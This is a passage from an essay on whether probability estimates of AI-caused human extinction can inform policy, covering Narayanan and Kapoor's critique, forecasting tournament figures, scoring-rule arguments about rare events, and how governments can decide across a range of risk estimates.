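In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the prior itself. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

They grant that no event has a single correct reference class. But insurers who use different data might disagree about the risk of a car accident by perhaps 20%, whereas in their view animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence at all about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers also have a theory that lets them extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and there is no such theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates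 vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Freitas-Groff's figures support this objection. His reference classes gave average risks from 0.0004% to 6.7%, and there is no rule for choosing among them. But the difficulty of choosing a reference class justifies a wide range of priors, and evidence can still change every estimate in that range. Superforecasters in the same tournament more than quadrupled their estimates when asked to suppose that highly advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

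In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can list every way AI might cause a catastrophe. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. This approach would give forecasters a fuller list of possibilities, but the underwriters would still be guessing, and if humanity went extinct, nobody could correct their estimates. The method suits smaller disasters better, including some that rival camps could use as precursors.

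Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether to trust their forecasts of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring higher, or about a trillion under a different scoring rule.

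These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected, though with difficulty. A good record on other rare events might still be weak evidence of accuracy about AI, so that part of the objection still holds.

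Their conclusion about policy rests partly on the democratic principle that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they can examine. They argue that a guess expressed as a number doesn't provide one. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk.

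The best reply came from a reader, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. A government that does nothing also relies on a view of the risk, even if it never states one.

A government can use the range without settling on one number. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of extinction, and is worth its cost if it removes more than half a percentage point of risk. It is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. That holds for the estimates of 1.3% and 5.0% but not for 0.038%, so the choice depends on the prior, and officials should say so openly. If the policy cost little enough to be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, it would be justified under all three estimates. Narayanan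 and Kapoor are right that a single disputed figure can't justify an expensive restriction, but the range can still inform the decision.

Another reader objected that an estimate of 5% may already assume that governments will act to reduce the danger, in which case it understates the risk if they do nothing. Better priors wouldn't solve this problem. To judge a policy, officials need one estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it.
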